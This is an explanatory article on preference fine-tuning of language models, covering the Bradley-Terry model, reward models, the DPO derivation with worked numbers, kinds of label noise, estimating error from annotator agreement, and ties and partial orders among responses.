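# Learning from noisy, tied and partially ordered preferences: what preference fine-tuning assumes about its data

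## How comparisons become a training signal

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of its responses are better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and therefore to every possible response to a prompt. Training on large collections of text makes it good at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions. Preference fine-tuning moves probability towards the responses that judges prefer. In each comparison, a person, or another model standing in for one, reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. An algorithm then uses many thousands of these comparisons to adjust the model's parameters.

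The method predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They had found that in some domains people compare more easily than they score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the InstructGPT models, extended it to a wide range of everyday requests, using rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

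Suppose an annotator compares two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A correctly explains how air scatters blue light. Response B repeats the myth that the sky reflects the ocean. The annotator marks A as better, which produces a preference pair with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. The label is a single bit, so it doesn't record how much better A is or how sure the annotator was.

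### From labels to scores

Getting from such bits to a measure of quality takes an assumption about how people choose, and most work uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response y a hidden score r(y). The preference probability, meaning the chance that a judge drawn from the relevant population prefers A to B, is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

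Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. They collect some two dozen arguments for it. In one, a judge perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly logistic, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Normally distributed errors lead instead to the Thurstone-Mosteller model, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data very similarly.

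Under the Bradley-Terry model, if judges prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. This condition is stricter than requiring a consistent ordering, and real comparisons can violate it.

Nobody observes the hidden scores, so a second network, the reward model, estimates them. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of next-word probabilities. Fitting it is logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression passes a weighted sum of inputs through σ to predict a yes-or-no outcome; here the difference between two rewards goes through σ, and the outcome is always "the chosen response won". The probability of the observed label is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r now stands for the network's estimate. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms,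 and maximising the product is the same as minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the model margin, written m from here on. (All logarithms are natural ones.)

Suppose 100 judges label the same pair and 73 choose A. The average loss is −0.73 log σ(m) − 0.27 log σ(−m), which is lowest where σ(m) = 0.73, at a margin m of about 1, so the fit recovers the preference probability. With only one label, the loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows, as if the preference probability were 100%. Only the other pairs, which share the same network parameters, and the limits that developers put on training keep the margin from growing indefinitely. Pairs normally have only one label. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, most comparisons had only one labeller, for reasons of cost.

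### Reward under a penalty

In the classical pipeline, developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Maximising reward alone is risky because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training pairs, and the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring responses. Developers therefore penalise the language model for diverging from the reference model, a frozen copy of it from before preference training.

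The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words: draw responses from the model in training, and average how much more probable, on a log scale, they are under that model than under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability 50–50 between two responses and training moves the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37.

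Training then maximises

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Because text is made of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate through the sampled responses. They instead use reinforcement learning, which tries responses and reinforces the ones that score well. This is why the whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

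### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method is derived algebraically from the same objective that the reinforcement learning optimizes.

First, find the model that maximises the penalised objective for a given reward. Define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

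where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best model. It is the reference model reweighted by reward. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of one response against another by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

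Nobody can compute Z, since it sums over every possible text. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β [ log( π_opt(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π_opt(B) / π_ref(B) ) ].

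The last step replaces the unknown π_opt with the model in training, π. The right-hand side becomes the DPO version of the model margin,

m = β [ log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) ],

and the loss for one pair is −log σ(m), exactly as for a reward model. The language model now does the reward model's job, with β times its log-probability relative to the reference model serving as the reward. β has also become the scale of the margin, the factor that converts a change in log-probabilities into units of the logistic curve.

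Rafailov and colleagues present DPO, with that last substitution, as optimising the same objective as RLHF. Zeng and colleagues argue that the two are not equivalent, because DPO drops the requirement that the trained model be the optimum for some reward. They reproduce a small example in which the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each and response C zero. The only labelled pair marks A as preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when B's probability falls to zero, however the rest is divided between A and C. The KL penalty in RLHF would rule out C, because the divergence is infinite if the trained model gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces. The DPO loss constrains only the responses in the labelled pairs, so the probabilities of other responses depend on chance and on how the network generalises.

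Early results differ on whether DPO or reinforcement learning trains better models. With GPT-4 as the judge, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison on dialogue, also judged by GPT-4, in which reinforcement learning won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

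### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters alters the loss fastest. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the reference model is frozen, so for one pair

gradient of loss = −β · σ(−m) · [ gradient of log π(A) − gradient of log π(B) ].

Each training step moves against this gradient, in the direction given by the bracket, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, and it equals one minus the probability that the model currently assigns to the label. The weight is close to 0 when the margin strongly agrees with the label, so the pair has little effect, and close to 1 when the margin strongly disagrees. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

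The whole calculation needs four numbers per pair. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes. Suppose that partway through training the sky example stands as follows, with β = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

| | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-probability of A (chosen) | −52.0 | −50.5 | +1.5 |
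| log-probability of B (rejected) | −46.0 | −49.5 | −3.5 |

The changes differ by 1.5 − (−3.5) = 5.0, so the margin is 0.1 × 5.0 = 0.5. The implied preference probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. At the start of training, when the two models were identical, the margin was 0, the loss 0.69 and the weight 0.5.

The margin is positive even though the model is still e (about 2.7) times as likely to write B as A. DPO measures how far the odds have moved from those of the reference model, which was about 400 times as likely to write B as A. The odds have therefore moved towards A by a factor of about 150.

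The same log-probabilities with β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.08. With a larger β, a smaller movement away from the reference model is enough to satisfy a label. The loss and weight at other margins are:

| Model margin m | Implied preference probability σ(m) | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
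| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The model margin is the only property of the pair that affects the weight. Two pairs with equal margins get the same weight, even if every judge would agree on one label and the other label was essentially random.

### What the data must be like

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists several premises of the Bradley-Terry model and warns that real preferences often violate them. The training code still runs when they do. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores matches the data, fitting gives the closest Bradley-Terry model, as measured by average KL divergence. The derivations of reward modelling and DPO both rest on four assumptions.

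1. Every pair has a winner. The Bradley-Terry model does allow two equal scores, but it then predicts a coin toss and never a tie, and the data format has no place for "neither". (Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, swap in older models that have a tie as a third outcome.) A violation would be an annotator who sees two equally good explanations of the blue sky, has to pick one, and picks the one on the left.

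2. One hidden score explains all comparisons. Cycles are impossible under this assumption, yet they can arise even within one person's choices when different qualities decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. A violation would be the case that Zeng and colleagues construct, in which three judges each have a perfectly consistent ranking but together prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two votes to one.

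3. Errors are independent and follow the logistic curve. Independence is doubtful when many pairs come from one sitting: the InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled these pairs together as separate data points. The logistic curve, for its part, makes mistakes vanish as the difference in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic for people and assumed a 10% chance of a random answer on any pair, which caps the preference probability at 95%. A violation would be an annotator who misreads the instructions one afternoon and mislabels a whole batch, including the pairs with an obvious winner.

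4. The labels come from the population whose preferences matter. For InstructGPT that population was about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time and worked from instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. A violation would be a medical assistant trained on the choices of laypeople who like a confident tone, when the doctors who will use it need to see the doubts.

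## What counts as a wrong label, and how common wrong labels are

A flipped label marks the worse response as the better one. Researchers usually can't count flipped labels because they don't know which response is worse. Most published "noise rates" therefore measure something else, such as how often labels contradict a second judge, a trained reward model or an automatic error detector. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran one such detector on five public datasets and got rates between 1.44% and 47.77%.

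The word "noise" also covers four different things, and collecting more labels per pair helps with only two of them.

### Four things called noise

Some labels go against the ranking by chance, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this. If two accurate summaries of the same news story differ by 1 in score because one is slightly clearer, the model predicts that 27% of labels will favour the less clear one. These labels are useful because removing them as mistakes would make the remaining labels unanimous, and the fitted gap would grow without limit. Adding annotators doesn't reduce the expected 27%, but it gives a more precise estimate of it, and a majority vote picks the clearer summary more reliably than one annotator does.

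A single person's choices vary too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, and ten of them came back three days later to repeat 75 of the comparisons. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. (Some of the others may have moved to "about the same" and not to the opposite side.)

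Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count every label that contradicts their reference ranking as noise, including this chance variation. One of their simulated judges takes the difference between two scores from a large reward model, divides it by a "temperature", and draws a label from the Bradley-Terry formula. A temperature of 1 gives the plain Bradley-Terry model. On summaries of Reddit posts, a temperature of 0.9 produced 20% noise and 1.25 produced 25%. On dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 0.75 produced 25% and 1.06 produced 30%. So if the reward model's scale is roughly right, labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly would still have a "noise rate" of just over 20% on the summaries and almost 30% on the dialogues.

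Random flips are unrelated to what the responses contain. For example, an annotator comparing 102 and 112 as answers to 17 × 6 might click the wrong button. Inattention can also cause random flips. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both responses before voting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

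Majority votes work well against random flips. With a flip rate ε of 20%, a majority of three annotators is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of five about 6%. But the proportions stay distorted however many people vote. If everybody prefers 102, only 80% of the labels will favor it.

Systematic error depends on the content of the responses. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One response answers correctly in 40 words. The other takes 300 words under friendly headings and gets the storage time wrong, but annotators who skim prefer it. If 60% of annotators make this mistake, adding more of them makes the wrong label more likely, because a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

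*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators tend to pick longer responses and responses that agree with the user's stated beliefs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, measured the length effect among experts. They had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers compared the results. The lawyers picked the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time, about 17 points above chance. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to reverse the order of lengths, and asked returning lawyers to judge 300 matched comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the advantage over chance, or roughly 11 of the 17 points, was associated with length. Pooling the lawyers' choices produced a ranking close to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, but quality and length rose together in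 the original documents, so pooling can't separate their effects.

It isn't obvious how much of this is error. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work often needs more words to cover edge cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a study in which two methods of removing the length effect more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

Finally, people can disagree without anyone being wrong. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists considerations for 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some annotators like the detail and others the brevity. Adding annotators would give a more accurate estimate of the split but wouldn't narrow it, and taking a majority vote would remove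 it from the data.

Some apparent differences of taste are different readings of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each annotator can be consistent, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem, but clearer instructions could. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly argues that training, guidelines and better interfaces can reduce annotation errors, while genuine variation between people should stay in the data.

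Sorting real labels into these kinds is hard. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to the person having no real opinion, 32% to a judgement made up on the spot, and 9% to carelessness or confusion about the task. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. That may be right, but random answers on a 100-point scale average about 50, so random answering alone would lower the ratings if most of the prompts were clearly harmful.

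### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues asked which kind of noise dominates in two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four annotators who compare the responses directly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who score both responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference in scores as the preference. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better. They did not count pairs with only ties and slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

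The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
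| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

"Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of an underspecified task. One response gave a self-description and the other gave a command prompt. The mix depends heavily on the prompts, as the zeros for HelpSteer2 show. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to test for harmful answers.

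Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste explains most disagreement and annotator error explains little. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites the finding as less than 25% "pure annotation error". But the last row of the table covers pairs in which a response contains a mistake that annotators may have missed or weighed differently, so it includes both wrong labels and differences of judgment.

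The other rows may hide errors too. The researchers couldn't see why each annotator chose a response, so they inferred causes from the texts. If two responses differ in length and one annotator misclicks, the pair looks like a disagreement about verbosity. The coding was moderately reliable. Three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better test would be to have the same annotators label the same pairs twice. If people contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict each other, differences in taste can't explain much of the disagreement. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that such self-contradiction matters, although it comes from different data.

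Whatever the cause of the disagreement, standard reward models still score one response well above the other. Zhang and colleagues trained several from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One, trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged scores, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they diverged, 1.34 where some significantly preferred each side, and 0.86 where most called a tie.

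The researchers also tested whether a small margin indicates disagreement. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would score 50%. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%. Training on every individual label, instead of a majority vote that discards the minority labels, didn't help. On MultiPref, it made the model less confident overall, with average confidence on agreed pairs falling from 0.79 to 0.67, but no better at identifying the pairs people disagreed on, with the score falling from 46% to 44%. A version that predicts both a mean and a variance for each response scored 62%, with practically the same accuracy at picking winners.

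Language models acting as judges also often pick a winner where people disagree. With a widely used judging prompt, one model picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which they agreed. When people disagreed over a response that complied and one that refused, the model chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Labels from such a judge would turn a split among people into a consistent preference for one side.

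### From agreement to error

Many papers estimate label error from how often judges agree. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared human annotators, two language models and the existing labels on summaries of Reddit posts in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, which introduced the ROPO method. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%. They interpreted this as roughly 25–45% noise, in effect subtracting agreement from 100%.

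Gao and colleagues also count disagreement between judges as noise when they put noise at 20–40% of preference pairs. One of their sources is a 2023 study of MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, which they cite for a noise rate of 19–37% among human judges. *MindTailor* (2026) gives that study's agreement rates as about 0.81 without ties and 0.63 with them. Subtracting these rates from one gives the same 19% and 37%, so the upper noise rate includes cases where one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

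Subtraction also ignores that either judge may be the one who is wrong. Suppose two judges err independently, each at rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 57% then implies an error rate of about 31%, and agreement of 76% implies about 14%. The estimate for the judges who agree more often is little more than half the 24% we would get by subtracting their agreement rate from 100%.

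Subtracting the agreement rate from 100% gives the correct error rate when the second judge is always right. *JudgmentBench* comes close to this case. About 17 lawyers judged each comparison between quality levels, and a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Subtraction gives an error rate of 34%, close to the 33% measured against the intended quality. The formula for two equally fallible judges would have given about 22%.

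Both calculations assume that all pairs are equally hard, which is clearly false. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that model judges agreed least when they compared outputs from two closely related models. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human judges agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and a model judge matched the human verdict more often when more of the humans agreed. Pan and colleagues argue more generally that error rates depend on the example.

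Suppose pairs vary in difficulty, so that half are obvious and nobody gets them wrong, while the other half are toss-ups. Judges agree on all the obvious pairs and half the toss-ups, so overall agreement is 75%. The average error rate is 25%. Subtracting agreement from 100% gives the right answer, while the formula gives 15%, which is too low.

In general, if e now varies from pair to pair,

agreement = 1 − 2 × average of e(1 − e).

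For a given level of agreement, the average error is lowest when every pair is equally hard and highest when every pair is either obvious or a toss-up. This follows because e(1 − e) is concave and is at least e/2 when e is at most one half. The two readings are therefore the ends of a range. Agreement of 76% means an average error between 14% and 24%, and agreement of 57% means one between 31% and 43%. Towards the upper end, most errors fall on toss-ups, many of which may be near-ties where a wrong label does less harm.

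Narrowing the range takes at least four votes on each pair, because with two options the rate at which three voters all agree can be calculated from the rate at which two agree.

The range matters for a claim in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers treat this as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels. Their model reaches 65.68%, so they infer that there is little room for improvement. But the test labels are majority votes, which are more reliable than single votes. If all pairs were equally hard, a perfect model would match a majority of three about 92% of the time. The ceiling is 71% only if experts always agree on some pairs and choose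 at random on the rest.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) shows that a model's agreement with human judgments can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. When 288 participants judged the quality of arguments, pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time, while a model judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time.

The range assumes that judges err independently on any given pair and that no pair misleads them more than half the time. Systematic error violates both assumptions. If every judge wrongly prefers the long answer about rice, agreement is 100% even though every label is wrong. Real disagreement makes the calculation overestimate the error rate. If the population splits evenly over the necklace answers and everyone reports their preference honestly, agreement is 50% but no labels are wrong.

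With those caveats, these are the error rates that several agreement figures imply for choices between two options:

| Source | Judges | Agreement | Error if all pairs are equally hard | Error if pairs are obvious or toss-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench study, 2023, without ties | People | 81% | 11% | 19% |
| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | People and models | 57–76% | 14–31% | 24–43% |
| Lv and colleagues, February 2026 | Experts | 71% | 17% | 29% |
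| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, February 2026 | Online participants | 56% | 33% | 44% |
| *MindTailor*, June 2026, without ties | Models | 82–91% | 5–10% | 9–18% |

Human agreement has not obviously risen since 2022, when InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Experts comparing professional work for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark, agreed only 71% of the time despite spending over an hour on the average comparison, so haste can't be the main reason they disagreed. Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, which makes disagreement more likely.

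Ties can affect agreement rates even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time, against 82.0% for two model judges. But the people chose opposite sides in only 10% of cases, and the models in about 7%. Most of the gap in agreement comes from cases where only one of the two judges called a tie.

Model judges generally agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), agreement was close to 80% among three doctoral students and above 90% among models. Models can share the same biases, so the second figure does not imply an error rate of 5–10%. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models chose a broad, vague overview, while most people preferred a response with specific technical details. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested automatic judges only on pairs where the user had called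 one response much better. A language model given the user's stored memories picked the user's choice 59.6% of the time, and a group of reward models averaged 58.8%. The automatic judges also favoured the personalised responses substantially more often than the users did.

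## Ties, incomparable pairs and partial orders

A preference pair may have no clear winner because the two responses are equally good, differ by less than the judge can notice, or are good in different ways, or because nobody has compared them. These situations call for different treatment, but a dataset that records only winners and losers doesn't distinguish them.

Take four answers to the question "How do vaccines work?", with marks out of ten for accuracy and clarity:

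| Response | Description | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Precise, in dense medical prose | 9 | 4 |
| B | Like A, with a small mistake and more jargon | 8 | 3 |
| C | Plain English, slightly simplified | 7 | 9 |
| D | A friendly analogy that misdescribes the immune system | 3 | 8 |

### Four kinds of order

A total order ranks every pair. Accuracy alone gives one: A, B, C, D.

A weak order also allows ties. Adding the two marks gives C 16, A 13, and B and D 11 each, so B and D share last place. *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 1998) defines a weak order by two conditions. If x is better than y, then y is not better than x. If x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. Together, these conditions sort the responses into tiers. Any finite weak order can be represented by giving each response a single numerical score,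 with equal scores for ties, and any list of scores produces a weak order.

A semiorder adds a threshold below which differences go unnoticed. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced it in 1956 as a model of human preference. Suppose a reader judges only accuracy and notices gaps of two marks or more. This reader can't separate A from B, or B from C, but prefers A to C and prefers all three to D.

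In a partial order, nothing is better than itself, and if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z (Kenig, 2018, *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*). Any pair can be left unranked as long as these two rules hold. For example, if a judge comparing four responses ranks one above another only when it wins on both accuracy and clarity, the judge might rank A above B and C above D but leave the other four pairs unranked.

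Every total order is a weak order, every weak order is a semiorder, and every semiorder is a partial order, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, no score s and threshold t can reproduce the two-criteria ranking of A to D. A beats B and C beats D, so s(A) ≥ s(B) + t and s(C) ≥ s(D) + t, which add up to s(A) + s(C) ≥ s(B) + s(D) + 2t. But A doesn't beat D and C doesn't beat B, so s(A) < s(D) + t and s(C) < s(B) + t, which add up to s(A) + s(C) < s(B) + s(D) + 2t. The two sums contradict each other, so the missing rankings can't come from blurred perception of one underlying quality.

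### A chain of small steps

An editor could add redundant phrases to C one at a time until there are 21 versions, each 0.1 marks less clear than the one before. A reader who only notices gaps of two marks or more can't tell any version from the next, but can tell that the first is clearer than the last. So "cannot tell apart" is not transitive. "Equally good" is transitive because it means having the same quality, so if the first version equals the second and the second equals the third, the first equals the third.

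A "tie" vote therefore supports only the weaker claim that the judge noticed no difference. A dataset that recorded all 20 neighbouring pairs as exactly equal would contradict the direct comparison of the first version with the last.

The plain Bradley-Terry model handles the chain without a threshold, although some models of ties build one into their probabilities. Suppose 52% of judges prefer each version to the next. The score difference per step is then log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. Over 20 steps this adds up to 1.6, so under the model 83% of judges would prefer the first version to the last.

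### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use a small improvement to tell ties from incomparable pairs. Suppose judges think that neither A nor C is better. Someone then fixes a clumsy sentence in A, and everyone agrees that the new version, A+, is better than A. If A and C were equal, A+ would also be better than C. If judges still think that neither A+ nor C is better, A and C were not equal.

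A pair can also stay unranked in this test because the difference is too small for judges to notice. Say C is really 1.5 marks better than A, and judges notice only gaps of two marks or more. Improving A by two marks, to A+, puts it only half a mark above C, so the pair remains unranked. A second two-mark improvement, to A++, puts it 2.5 marks above C, which judges notice. Two noticeable improvements always break a tie of this kind, because C started less than one threshold above A. If C stays unranked against A, A+ and A++, no score with a fixed threshold can explain the judgements.

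Real judges are noisy, so the test needs probabilities. Suppose they split 50–50 between A and C, and 90% prefer A+ to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, r(A) = r(C), so 90% should also prefer A+ to C. A result close to 50% would be evidence against a single score. It wouldn't prove that A and C are incomparable, because a repaired sentence is harder to notice when the two texts are otherwise very different.

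An unlabelled pair differs from a tied or incomparable one because one more judgement might settle which response is better, and sometimes the existing labels already do. If A beats B and B beats a fifth response, A also beats the fifth.

| Why the pair has no winner | If someone slightly improves one response | If a more discerning judge looks |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | The improved response wins | Still a tie |
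| Too close to notice | Often still no winner | The better response wins |
| Incomparable | Usually still no winner | Still no winner |
| Never compared | Still unknown until someone compares them | The judge supplies the missing verdict |

The literature doesn't always use these terms this way. Kenig calls items with the same star rating "incomparable", but the ratings sort items into ranked groups, which form a weak order. Two four-star answers might be equally good, too close for a five-point scale to separate, or good in different ways.

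### What a forced label leaves out

Responses are often incomparable when quality is judged on several criteria. A cautious rule ranks response x above response y only if x is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule ranks fewer pairs as criteria are added. If K criteria were independent and never tied, one response would win on all of them in a fraction 2^(1−K) of pairs, which is half for two criteria and one in 16 for five. The rule ranks more pairs when the criteria tend to agree.

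Annotators who must pick a winner have to weigh the criteria against each other. Suppose an annotator choosing between A and C gives accuracy a weight w and clarity a weight 1 − w. A scores 4 + 5w and C scores 9 − 2w, so A wins when w is above 5/7, or about 0.71. We can infer from a label for A only that the annotator's weight is above this threshold. Another annotator with a weight of 0.6 would choose C, and neither would be wrong. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) argues on these grounds that the limitation of pairwise DPO is structural, because one binary comparison can't represent a trade-off between, say, helpfulness, factuality and safety. When the label favors A, DPO raises the probability of the whole response relative to C, including A's dense prose.

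*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image generators. In its example, the prompt asks for a cow and her calf grazing in a green field. One image has the right content and composition but looks flat, while the other has beautiful texture but departs from the prompt. The annotator's single choice labels one image as better in every respect.

They analyse Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for models that generate images by removing noise in many steps. For any one dimension, such as composition, they divide the pairs into an aligned set, where the chosen image is also better on that dimension, and a conflict set, where it is worse. An update on an aligned pair makes progress on composition, and an update on a conflicting pair loses ground. Write p_a and p_c for the shares of the two sets, and m_a and m_c for the average size of the gain or loss.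 Then

variance of progress ≥ p_a · p_c · (m_a + m_c)².

If 30% of pairs conflict and both sizes are 1, average progress is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The variance is at least 0.3 × 0.7 × 4 = 0.84, so the standard deviation is at least 0.92, more than twice the average. Liu and colleagues conclude that conflicts make training oscillate and settle on a worse model.

The inequality is correct, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Suppose every annotator gives composition a weight of 70% and texture 30%. A single score, the weighted sum, then explains every label, yet many pairs still conflict on texture and the inequality still applies. On those pairs, annotators want to trade some texture for better composition. Gradients in ordinary training also vary from example to example, and much of that variation averages out.

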